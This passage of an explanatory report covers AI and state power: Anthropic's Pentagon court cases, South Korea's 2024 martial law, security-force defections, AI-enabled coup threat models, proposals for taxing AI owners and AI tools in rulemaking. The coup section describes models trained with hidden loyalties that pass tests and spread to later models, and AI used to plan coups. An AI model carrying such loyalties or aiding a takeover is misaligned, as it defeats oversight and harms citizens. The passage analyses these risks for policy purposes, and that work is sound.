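| Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Exclude Anthropic from Pentagon contracts because "any person" might sabotage or manipulate the product | Washington appeals court upheld it, 2–1 |

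In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. The Pentagon had claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government did not answer Anthropic's evidence that the company could not access a model once it was installed, and largely abandoned the point. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them in public. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

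The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, was more deferential to the government from the start. In April, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), it refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military supplies during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* attributes the different result partly to the wording of the second law, which covers any person and not just adversaries. The majority found that the way Anthropic had trained Claude could itself limit military operations, even if the company never touched the installed model.

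The majority's evidence included an occasion when Claude refused to answer researchers at another agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). According to the milder account in the California record, the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent.

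The two courts also disagreed about motive. The Washington majority attributed Anthropic's exclusion to the failed contract talks and saw no causal connection with the company's public statements. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer criticises this reasoning in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) and asks whether a cloud provider that threatened to cut off service over an unpaid bill would now count as a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

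### Who needed whom

The Pentagon could not stop using Claude immediately. It used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In September, Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) described a fast-tracked migration that was still under way. Replacing one supplier therefore took about seven months, and was possible because rivals were willing to take over. The Pentagon depended heavily on AI companies as a group but much less on any one of them.

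Other parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's products. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that by December, vetted public-sector security teams could use Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws, on a government cloud service. In an earlier trial, one analyst at the contractor Booz Allen used a previous version to review eight working systems in 12 days. Booz Allen says such a review used to take a larger team several months. A government used to that speed would find it hard to return to slower reviews.

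Anthropic could afford to lose a $200 million agreement, but Hegseth's ban on contractors was a much bigger threat. Taken literally, it covered Amazon and Google, which hold military contracts and also supply Anthropic with computing power. A government may therefore not need to seize an AI company to control it, because it can threaten the company's suppliers, though a court stopped the government in this case.

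Trump and Hegseth argued that elected leaders, not technology executives, should decide how the military fights. That is a serious democratic argument, and it would be hard to answer if Anthropic had wanted to approve individual missions. But the company was defending limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the two technologies most likely to let a ruler govern without citizens' cooperation. On those limits, Anthropic's position protected citizens better than the government's did.

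Anthropic's terms were weak protection, though, because it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or enforce the terms by technical means, and a company can change its terms whenever it likes. OpenAI stated in July that its Pentagon contracts also rule out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the wording alone can't explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic. The contracts may differ over who decides whether a use is allowed, or officials may have objected mainly to Anthropic arguing with them in public.

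### Regulators and a voluntary accord

Civilian regulators work more slowly. On 30 September 2026 an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer protection law, confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry had been under way for weeks. The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents and sue them for unfair or deceptive practices. Its independence from the president is less certain, because Trump dismissed both Democratic commissioners in March 2025. State governments can act separately, and California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices in November. The company called the suit unfair.

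The day before the FTC official's statement, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic was one of the six, and signed four days after losing in Washington. The accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, so the government has to rely on the companies to keep their promises. It also gives citizens no right to see an audit or to complain about a breach. By signing, the companies gained some goodwill from a president who had shown what he could do to companies that lacked it.

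The European Commission has much stronger formal powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind that can do many different tasks. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

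These powers work because AI companies want to sell to about 450 million Europeans. A company can threaten to withhold its products, and in 2024 Meta held back a new model from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Europe also depends on American models and computing power, and Trump has threatened tariffs over its digital rules. If Europeans lost their wages to automation, they would matter less as customers, and the Commission would have less leverage over the companies. The Commission also has no say over military AI, which is exempt from the EU's AI Act. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, notes that a dispute like Anthropic's with the Pentagon could not take the same form in Europe.

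### Six hours in Seoul

All these governments act through people, who sometimes don't fully carry out orders. On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law after months of conflict with an opposition that controlled parliament. Under the constitution, a majority of parliament's 300 members can vote to end martial law, so to keep it in force he had to prevent 151 of them from meeting to vote. The times below are approximate.

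| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10.27 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law on television |
| 10.48 p.m. | Police start closing the gates of the National Assembly |
| 11.00 p.m. | A military decree bans all political activity, including parliament's |
| 11.48 p.m. | Helicopters carrying special forces begin landing at the Assembly |
| 12.34 a.m. | Soldiers break windows and enter the main building |
| 1.01 a.m. | The 190 members present vote unanimously to end martial law |
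| 4.27 a.m. | Yoon announces that he will lift it |

Crowds gathered outside, members climbed over fences, and staff blocked the corridors with furniture. Several officers also slowed the operation. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, whose command controlled the airspace over central Seoul, refused the helicopters permission to enter three times, delaying them by about 42 minutes. Without that delay, soldiers might have been inside the building more than an hour before the vote. If they had kept out 40 of the members who voted, the motion would have failed.

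Colonel Cho Sung-hyun testified that his commander had ordered him to drag members out of the building. Cho told his reinforcements not to cross a bridge on the way. The head of the special forces testified that Yoon himself had told him to break down the doors and remove the members, and that he had not obeyed. Yoon denied giving such an order.

Officers who might face prosecution had good reason to call themselves reluctant, and others planned the operation or obeyed. But the Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office in April 2025, also accepted that parliament had been able to vote partly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. Many South Koreans remembered, or had learned at school, how soldiers killed protesters in Gwangju under martial law in 1980.

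### When security forces change sides

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns to overthrow governments or win territory between 1900 and 2006. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), they report that 53 per cent of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. They argue that this is partly because large peaceful crowds are more likely to include soldiers' relatives and neighbours, and are harder to portray as a threat. They estimate the chance of security force defections at around 60 per cent for the largest nonviolent campaigns.

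Some of this relationship may run the other way, because soldiers also desert when they see that a government is about to fall. The relationship also does not always hold. Chenoweth later found that only about a third of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 2010s, when nearly all police and soldiers were still human.

Rulers can choose soldiers who are unlikely to sympathise with a crowd. Sharon Erickson Nepstad compared the 2011 uprisings in Egypt, Bahrain and Syria. Egypt's army eventually abandoned President Hosni Mubarak, but Bahrain's forces stayed loyal to the monarchy. Bahrain's Sunni rulers had recruited many of their troops from abroad and kept out most of the Shia majority. Replacing soldiers with machines would take this method further, because machines have no family ties to protesters.

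### Automated policing and weapons

*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja and colleagues, combined records of Chinese police purchases of facial recognition with news reports of several thousand protests and other incidents. Local police bought more of the technology after unrest. People protest more on fine days, so the researchers used the weather to test whether facial recognition worked. Fine weather brought out fewer protests where police had already bought more of the technology. Companies that won police contracts went on to develop more software, including for private customers.

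The news reports will have missed some protests, and police who bought facial recognition may have become stricter in other ways. But the study suggests that surveillance takes effect at an earlier stage than the defections Chenoweth and Stephan describe. If people stay at home because a camera might identify them, soldiers never have to decide whether to fire on a crowd. Police officers still had to question or arrest the people these systems identified.

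Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider what would happen without those officers in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They describe three dangers:

- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. In Seoul, Yoon would then have had no colonels to persuade.
- Somebody inside an AI company could train a model with a secret loyalty. The model would behave normally in tests, and could pass the same loyalty on to later models it helped to build. An army that bought it might be arming the company's chief executive without knowing it.
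- A small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a coup or break into military computers. It would not need control of the army beforehand.

The paper analyses what could happen and offers no evidence that anybody is trying it. The first danger also requires machines that can hold a city and keep themselves supplied, which armies do not yet have. Von Knebel adds that, besides making repression cheaper, AI could protect an autocrat against coups by his own side.

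Davidson and colleagues recommend that military AI follow the law instead of any individual, that outsiders check it for hidden loyalties, and that armies buy from several developers. But the Washington ruling makes it harder for the United States to buy AI that refuses unlawful orders. If training that might limit military operations makes a supplier a security risk, a company could lose its contracts for training its models to refuse some orders, even if it intends them to refuse only illegal ones. The Pentagon would not want the supplier to decide which orders are illegal. A law specifying which orders AI must refuse would avoid this problem, provided that courts could enforce it against the military.

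### State control, owner control or a merger

Conflicts between states and AI owners could end with the state controlling the owners, the owners controlling the state, or the two merging into one group.

Yukos and Ant are clear examples of state control, and the Anthropic case is a less clear one. State control helps citizens if they control the state and can, for instance, vote to tax AI profits. Otherwise it gives the ruler a richer source of power, much as nationalised oil did.

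No AI company controls a large state, but some owners already make decisions that governments used to make. In 2022 Ukraine's army relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Musk refused Ukraine's request to extend the service to Crimea for a drone attack on Russian warships. Ukraine had a large army but could not overrule him, because the satellites belonged to a company in another country. The American government was much better placed to overrule him. Small countries that rent their AI from abroad may therefore come under an owner's control long before the United States or China does.

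A merger can follow from either of the others. In 2004, while the state was breaking up Yukos, Vladimir Putin's deputy chief of staff, Igor Sechin, became chairman of Rosneft, the company that received Yukos's best assets. After that, it made little sense to ask whether the state controlled the oil industry or the industry controlled the state. The Chinese facial recognition industry shows a milder form of the same tendency, since the police need the software and the companies grow through police contracts.

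These outcomes can be hard to tell apart from outside. Reporters and courts mostly learn about cases where somebody refused. If a company gives a government everything it asks for, or a government never asks because it expects a refusal, there is no case to report. A few public conflicts therefore can't show how often states win.

A merger of government and AI owners would probably be the worst outcome for citizens, because the two would no longer take each other to court. In the lawsuit between the Pentagon and Anthropic, each side had a reason to publish the other's emails and argue before a judge, and citizens learned what their government wanted to do with AI.

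## Tax data and proposals: who would fund the state

Governments pay for courts, police and AI contracts mainly with taxes, and a large part of those taxes comes from people's work. If AI took over that work, the money would have to come from somewhere else, and whoever supplied it might gain influence that taxpayers have now.

### Where the money comes from

The table uses figures from the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025). They cover all levels of government in 2023, the latest year with a full breakdown for all 38 member countries.

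| Share of tax revenue | OECD average | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Personal income tax | 23.7% | 40.0% |
| Social security contributions | 25.5% | 23.5% |
| Taxes on goods and services | 31.3% | 16.6% |
| Corporate income tax | 11.9% | 8.6% |
| Property taxes | 5.1% | 11.3% |
| Other | 2.6% | 0.1% |

Personal income tax falls on more than wages. In a separate chapter, the OECD (2025) divided it by source for 29 countries. On average, it raised 8.6 per cent of national output, with 6.0 percentage points coming from employees' pay and only 0.5 from capital income such as dividends and rent. Applying this split to the OECD average suggests that about 42 per cent of all tax revenue comes from employment, 31 per cent from consumption and 18 per cent from capital and property. In the United States, where wages supplied more than half of federal income tax in 2022, the share from employment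 is probably between 44 and 63 per cent.

Unemployment reduces a government's tax revenue and raises its spending. Suppose a worker pays £7,000 a year in income tax and contributions, and £3,000 in taxes on what she buys. If she loses her job, receives £10,000 in benefits and pays only £1,000 in consumption taxes, the government is £19,000 a year worse off. Such losses give even a government that cares little about its citizens a reason to keep them healthy, trained and employed.

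States still depend on taxes on labour. Tax revenue reached a record 34.1 per cent of output on average in 2024, and the OECD (2025) attributes the increase mainly to those taxes. But capital has been contributing more. The share of personal income tax from capital income rose between 2011 and 2023 in 18 of the 28 countries with full figures. Across a wider group of 135 countries and territories, corporate tax rose from 12.3 per cent of tax revenue in 2000 to 17.3 per cent in 2023, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue* (2026).

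### The rate is not the main problem

Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income. Workers receive 60 and pay tax at 30 per cent, and owners of capital receive 40 and pay 20 per cent. The government collects 18 from labour and 8 from capital, 26 in all. The table shows what happens as income moves from workers to owners.

| Labour's income | Capital's income | Revenue if tax rates stay the same | Capital tax rate needed to raise 26 |
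|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 26 | 20% |
| 30 | 70 | 23 | 24.3% |
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 26% |

Even without any wages, a 26 per cent tax on capital would pay for the same government. Many countries already have corporate tax rates around that level.

But that government would spend nothing extra on people who had lost their wages. Workers originally took home 42 units after tax. Replacing half of this would raise the required tax rate to 47 per cent, and replacing all of it to 68 per cent. If AI also doubled the economy, a rate of 34 per cent would be enough to replace all 42 units. A rich automated economy could therefore support everybody at tax rates that some countries already charge on high salaries, provided it could collect the tax.

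### Profits that move

A tax on profits is harder to collect because a company can choose where its profits appear. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), which argues for a tax on AI use, notes that AI companies can transfer intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. Suppose an AI company earns €100 million in a country that taxes profits at 30 per cent, but its local branch pays €90 million to an affiliate abroad for the right to use the model. If the affiliate pays 15 per cent, the company's total tax falls from €30 million to €16.5 million, and the country where the customers are gets only €3 million.

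Ireland has gained a lot from attracting multinationals. Its corporation tax receipts grew almost fivefold in ten years to nearly €33 billion in 2025, about 24 per cent of its tax revenue, according to The Irish Times' *State’s total tax revenue has doubled since 2015* (2026). Ten companies have typically paid more than half of the corporation tax.

Governments have tried to limit this competition. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 per cent for large multinationals. In June 2025, after Congress threatened a retaliatory tax, the other members of the G7 agreed to exempt American companies from the main rules of the minimum tax. That month Canada dropped a tax on digital services after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Countries without large AI companies of their own may therefore have to bargain with the American government as well as with the owners of AI.

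### Wealth without a price

A wealth tax requires a valuation, which is difficult for a company whose shares do not trade on a stock market. A 5 per cent tax on the whole of OpenAI would have raised $75 billion at the valuation it sought in November 2026, but $62.5 billion at the one it got. The owner may also have little cash. Ynetnews' *The ‘Avengers’ won* gives the example of Patrick Collison, whose wealth is mostly in Stripe, an unlisted payments company he co-founded.

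Letting owners pay in shares would solve much of this. A government that takes 5 per cent of the shares gets 5 per cent of the company, whatever it is worth. The government would then have to decide whether to keep the shares.

Owners can also choose when to receive income. Before a 2024 tax reform, owners of closely held Dutch businesses paid themselves extra profits. The OECD reports that the share of personal income tax from self-employment, which includes such payments, rose from 21.9 to 28.9 per cent in a year. Owners of growing companies can wait much longer, because they generally owe no income tax on share gains until they sell.

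### California's billionaire tax

In November 2026 Californians rejected Proposition 40, a one-time 5 per cent tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion. It would have applied to around 250 people, according to Dolan and Iyer's *California voters reject one-time wealth tax on billionaires*. Most of the money would have gone to health care.

California voters rejected the proposed billionaire tax by 52 per cent to 48. They also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which protects owners by banning future state taxes on financial assets, business interests and intellectual property, as well as retroactive taxes. The legislature can't override the ban, and only another popular vote can remove it, according to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*.

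The main committee against the tax raised more than $333 million, nearly three times what the two AI networks spent on the whole of the 2026 congressional elections. Opponents outspent supporters by about ten to one. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin gave $102 million. He had moved to Nevada before 1 January 2026, the date that decided who would owe the tax. If he had remained a resident, a 5 per cent tax on his estimated fortune of $260 billion would have cost him about $13 billion. His donation was less than 1 per cent of that amount.

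More than two thirds of the committee's donations in the last six weeks came as shares, so donors avoided capital gains tax on them. The donors stayed in the background, and the advertisements featured emergency workers and local organisations.

Money was probably not the only reason for the result. Governor Gavin Newsom, his Democratic successor and the state's largest teachers' union all opposed the tax. Supporters expected it to raise $100 billion, but a Stanford study reported by CBS News estimated about $30 billion. The study estimated that billionaires who had already left took 30 per cent of the taxable wealth with them. Their departure alone would have reduced the $100 billion to about $70 billion, so the two estimates must also differ for other reasons. Acemoglu and another economist, Joseph Stiglitz, supported the tax and noted that venture funding in California had increased since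 it was announced.

Other taxes on the rich did better with voters. Washington kept a 9.9 per cent tax on household income above $1 million, Colorado approved higher rates for high earners, and California extended a higher income tax on people earning more than about $371,000. Voters were willing to tax high incomes even where they would not tax wealth. But income taxes raise little from AI owners who hold on to their shares, as most founders do.

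### From wages to consumption to capital

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, expect governments to need different taxes at different stages of automation. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, as Korinek and Lockwood disclose, and the company had no say in the analysis.) They first show why raising taxes on the remaining workers would not help for long. The most that a government can collect from labour, as a share of output, is:

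(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly people cut their working hours when they keep less of their pay. If ε is 0.5, the limit is 46 per cent of output when capital receives 40 per cent of income, and 26 per cent when it receives 70 per cent. The limit falls to zero when capital receives all income.

In the first stage, people still buy most of what the economy produces, so Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes. A steady consumption tax of 25 per cent has the same effect as a 20 per cent tax on wages and existing wealth. Under the consumption tax, somebody with £100 buys £80 of goods and pays £20 in tax. Under the other tax, they pay the £20 first and spend the remaining £80. Either way, owners keep the full return on new investment. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that raising all current American tax revenue through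 a consumption tax would take a rate of about 37.5 per cent.

They would also tax rents, meaning profits beyond what was needed to make an investment worthwhile. Rents are hard to recognise. Suppose ten companies each invest £100 million, nine lose everything and the tenth ends up with £1.1 billion. The tenth appears to have made an enormous excess profit, but together the ten companies earned a return of only 10 per cent.

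In the second stage, consumption taxes miss most of the economy, because a few owners already have more than they can spend and their AI systems reinvest nearly everything. The government then has to tax capital. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing tree. In their simplest model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at about 4 per cent. If AI capital grew from 100 to 120 in a year, a 4 per cent tax would take 4.8.

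That rate depends on how willing people are to wait. Under another common assumption, people who expect to be much richer later want more of the money now, and the best rate rises to about 11 per cent, or 13 units out of the 120. Both rates come from a model in which the government acts for citizens and owners can't hide, move or lobby, so citizens might want these rates but be unable to get them.

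Most rich countries already have a value added tax, and corporate tax could develop into a tax on AI capital. *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (Weinzierl, 2025) lists earlier tax innovations, such as the modern income tax, and describes them as sometimes belated responses to major economic change. A legislature that wanted to act could probably do so faster this time because it would be adapting existing taxes.

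### A tax on tokens

A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or writes. Companies already charge many customers by the token, and Irwin and colleagues propose adding a percentage tax to that charge. The tax would go to the country where the customer is, wherever the model runs. This would make profit shifting much less useful and give poorer countries a share of the revenue.

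Companies might understate how many tokens they had sold, so cloud providers would check the counts. Providers that could not do this would charge according to average use for that type of model, or demand access to the model's inner workings. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that only demanding access would work today. They also have no ready solution for companies that run open models on their own computers and never buy tokens.

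Like Korinek and Lockwood, they would exempt business use to avoid discouraging investment. A firm that replaced its accountants with AI would therefore not pay the tax, which seems to conflict with their aim of removing the tax advantage that machines have over workers. A tax on the firm's final products could still capture some of the savings, but an ordinary value added tax already does that.

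Irwin and colleagues prefer a tax on tokens to a tax on computation because a more efficient model might need half the computation to write the same text. But a percentage tax on tokens has a similar weakness, because if competition halves the price of a token, the tax revenue from it halves too. A fixed charge per token would avoid this but would make cheap models relatively more expensive.

### The risk of having few taxpayers

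All these taxes would help a government pay for regulators, courts and perhaps its own computing power. Without them, it might have to borrow from the owners of AI or ask them for favours. But Irwin and colleagues warn that a state that depends on AI revenue could lose interest in its citizens, as oil states often have. They propose passing the tax early, while governments still have a reason to. That addresses the risk that the tax never passes, but the new revenue would still come from the AI industry.

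Suppose five firms supply equal shares of the 26 units of revenue in the earlier example. If one leaves, the government loses a fifth of its budget, so each firm can make a threat that no single worker could. A government in this position may side with the firm, as Ireland did with Apple. When the European Commission ordered Ireland in 2016 to collect €13 billion in unpaid tax from the company, the two fought the order in court for eight years. In California, opponents of Proposition 40 similarly warned that the state already relied heavily on the income tax of the rich and could not risk driving them away.

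Consumption taxes would spread tax payments across the whole population but might not restore citizens' leverage. If people lived on state benefits, they would be paying the tax with money the government had given them. A 25 per cent tax would return £20 of every £100 they spent.

### Stakes and shares

Governments could instead own part of the AI industry. A state that owned 26 per cent of all capital would be entitled to the same 26 units as in the tax example, and its income would rise automatically if AI succeeded. Korinek and Lockwood favour such stakes as insurance, because they gain value just when taxes on wages fail. They also discuss windfall clauses, in which companies voluntarily promise to share exceptional profits, and universal basic capital, which would give every citizen shares.

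Early versions of shared ownership exist. In August 2025 the American government took a stake of almost 10 per cent in the chip maker Intel, without a board seat. Under a law passed that July, it also puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. That $1,000 is far too little to live on. At a 4 per cent return, an income of $20,000 a year requires $500,000 per person, or about $170 trillion for the whole population, which is close to the total net worth of American households in 2025. To live on their returns, citizens would need large holdings in companies that then grew enormously.

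The three arrangements differ in who could later take the money away.

| | Who receives it first | Who could take it away |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on AI income | The government | A legislature that cuts the tax, a company that moves its profits, or a foreign government that threatens tariffs |
| Public stake | A state fund | A government that sells or spends it, or controlling owners who stop paying dividends |
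| Citizens' own shares | Citizens | A legislature that seizes or heavily taxes them, controlling owners who stop paying dividends, or buyers who get them cheaply |

Governments can easily draw on public funds in a crisis. Ireland set up a fund in 2001 to pay for future pensions, and after the financial crash the government used about €20 billion of it to rescue banks. Alaska's constitution has protected the capital of the state's fund better than ordinary law protected the dividend. A fund also leaves citizens dependent on the government for any payment.

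Private ownership is not secure either. In 2010 Hungary told about three million people that they would lose future state pension rights if they kept their savings in private pension funds, and nearly all of them moved the money to the state. Russia began giving citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, but many people were poor and sold them for very little. A ban on selling would prevent such sales, but it would not stop a government from pressuring people to hand over their assets.

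Shares still have an advantage over a tax that has yet to pass. AI owners can block a new tax, as they did in California, but to take shares from millions of citizens they would need a new law, which might weaken the property rights that protect the owners' own shares. However, if founders keep most of the votes, citizens could own half of a company and be unable to make it pay them anything, so their shares would need to carry votes or a guaranteed dividend. Dividends would also make citizens taxpayers again, but the government could collect the tax directly from the companies and would lose no revenue if citizens refused to pay.

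## Observed uses of AI in making and changing law

The law has to change before citizens can tax AI owners or the owners can take away citizens' shares. Changing it takes time for research and drafting, which AI can already do quickly, and time for other people to comment, agree or settle a dispute. How much AI could shorten institutional lag depends partly on how much of the total time each takes.

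### How long a federal regulation takes

American federal regulations are useful for measuring institutional lag because many steps in making them have known time limits. After Congress passes a law, an agency writes detailed rules to carry it out. Agencies publish more than 2,000 final regulations a year on average, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. Significant ones also go to OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations. OIRA normally has up to 90 days for its review and can extend it once by up to 30 days, according to Morgan Lewis' *Speeding Up Deregulation* (2025).

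| Step | Usual time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Research and draft the proposal | Months to years | Drafting, evidence and internal negotiation |
| White House review of the proposal | Up to 90 days, or 120 with an extension | Outside review |
| Public comment | Usually 30 to 60 days | Consultation |
| Study the comments and write the final rule | Months to years | Drafting and judgement |
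| White House review of the final rule | Up to 90 days, or 120 with an extension | Outside review |
| Wait before the rule takes effect | Usually 30 days, or 60 for major rules | Compulsory waiting |
| Lawsuits, if anybody sues | Often a year or more | Court review |

In 2009 GAO found that 16 rules it examined had taken about 4 years on average, ranging from about 1 year to nearly 14. Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* gives a median of only 401 days from the first notice to the final rule, partly because that count leaves out the work before the notice. Rules with large economic effects take longer. Those finished in 2016 took 3.8 years, compared with a usual average of 2.4, according to Safety+Health's *Public Citizen*.

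If both White House reviews take the full 90 days, and the comment period and the final wait take 60 days each, a rule needs 300 days even if drafting takes no time. An agency that normally needs four years could in theory save almost 80 per cent of that time, but much of the time beyond those 300 days goes to collecting data, settling technical questions and negotiating with people who want different rules. In *Don't Believe the Hype*, a paper for the campaign group Public Citizen, Skerry argues that the largest obstacle is corporate and political opposition to finishing rules, which drafting tools don't remove.

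AI can save less time once a proposal has appeared. A 60-day comment period and a 90-day review could account for 150 of the median 401 days. If AI halved the other 251, the total would fall by a little under a third, to about 275 days.

### Lawmaking in the Emirates

In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which would use AI to help draft, review and amend laws. The Express Tribune reported that officials expected AI to make lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster and halve its cost, but these figures came from internal projections. A month later, in *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025), the Secretariat predicted that the time needed would fall "from months to weeks" and promised that human legislators would still approve and issue every law.

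The government followed this in January 2026 with a white paper, which its co-author PwC calls a road map. The white paper puts coherence and clarity ahead of "faster law", according to Pinsent Masons. These are targets and principles, so they aren't evidence of how much time AI has saved.

However, the country's political system makes a large saving plausible. Digital Watch's *AI to draft and amend UAE laws* cites experts who think centralised government allows rapid adoption. The Federal National Council, the nearest thing to a parliament, can debate federal laws but can't block them, so few people outside the government have to agree.

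Suppose drafting a law takes six months in two countries, and getting outside consent takes one month in the first and twelve in the second. If AI cuts drafting to one month, the total time falls from 7 months to 2 in the first country (71 per cent) and from 18 to 13 in the second (28 per cent). AI therefore shortens the process proportionally more where fewer people can refuse consent.

The Emirati plan would also connect laws directly to government databases to enforce them immediately. That could remove another delay, since officials who carry out a law can question it or apply it slowly.

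### A tool for deleting regulations

The United States began by using AI to select rules for repeal. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team that Elon Musk led until May 2025, built a tool to analyse roughly 200,000 federal regulations and planned to eliminate about half of them by January 2026, according to The Washington Post's *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations*. By July 2025 the tool had been used to complete "decisions" on 1,083 sections of regulations, according to a repost of the article on The Jackpot.

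Documents from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), released as *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), describe how one version of the tool worked. It compared each section of HUD's regulations with the statutes behind it and marked whether those statutes required the section. Staff recorded in a spreadsheet whether they agreed, and software turned their answers into draft repeals. DOGE planned to add features to analyse public comments and draft the final rule.

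Staff could overrule the tool, but the guide treated elimination as "the default case". Staff had to write three or four sentences to justify keeping a section that the tool had marked for deletion, but only about one to delete a section that it had marked for keeping. The criteria covered whether a rule imposed significant costs on private parties or impeded innovation, as well as legal questions, so whoever wrote the AI's instructions had already made some of the political choices.

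The tool's developers claimed that it saved 93 per cent of staff time. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD* gives the reduction as from about 36 hours to 2.4. The developers' estimates don't look reliable. They allowed lawyers ten hours without AI, and 12 minutes with it, to analyse and answer more than 100,000 comments. Ten hours is about a third of a second per comment, and a former Labor Department official told FedScoop that this work often took weeks, even on rules that the department wanted quickly.

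One HUD employee said the tool had wrongly described some language as going beyond the statute, according to The Daily Beast's *DOGE Goons Use AI to Delete Hundreds of Federal Regulations*. A person familiar with the HUD documents told FedScoop that they do not show whether the department repealed any rules on the tool's advice. Ascher and Lewis write in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that the large number of repeals DOGE had expected to reach OIRA in autumn 2025 had "yet to materialize".

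### Twenty-minute drafts

The Department of Transportation planned to have AI write new rules. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that, at a demonstration the month before, a presenter told more than 100 staff that Google's Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues "We want good enough" and "We're flooding the zone," according to meeting notes. He said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes, and he wanted rules to go from an idea to White House review within 30 days.

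In the demonstration, the presenter took a topic from the audience and Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of a proposed rule, though one employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text of the rule itself. The department had also used AI to draft one aviation rule, which it had not yet published when ProPublica's article appeared. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted the department's claim to lead the government in this, and one called it a "marketing thing".

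The more common uses are narrower. Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether each comment supports or opposes a proposal, while the Transportation Department uses it to sort comments by subject and sentiment. The Treasury has reported a tool that can find rules to repeal and draft the documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). These uses probably save officials some working hours, but they won't necessarily bring the final rule forward.

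### Ballot initiatives

Citizens in some places can propose a law and put it to a vote. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) argues that AI will make such initiatives cheaper and more frequent by drafting the text, organising signature collection and tailoring arguments to each voter. He regards initiatives as a safety valve for public anger, but fears that AI could make them destabilising by leaving too little time for debate.

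In his main example, which is invented, an AI system with unknown backers drafts a plan for mass deportations in a European country in 2029 and quickly gets it onto the ballot, where it passes with 58 per cent of the vote. In the real events he describes, such as a fake recording before Slovakia's 2023 election, AI was used to persuade people, not to draft laws. These events show that some of the techniques exist, but not that AI has already shortened the path to a vote.

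A campaign for a new statute in California needs more than half a million valid signatures and usually pays people to collect them, which costs more than drafting the initiative. AI could help find willing voters, but each one still has to sign. A small group could therefore draft a tax on AI owners cheaply but be unable to pay for the signatures, let alone for a campaign as large as the one against the billionaire tax.

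Voters' attention is also limited. A voter who spends two hours studying a ballot has 12 minutes for each proposal if there are 10, but only three minutes if there are 40.

### Laws about AI still move slowly

If AI had made lawmaking much faster, the rules on AI would be an obvious place to see the effect. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026, with some following a year later. A second law, part of the Digital Omnibus package, has moved those dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The first of these duties will begin more than six and a half years after the Commission's proposal.

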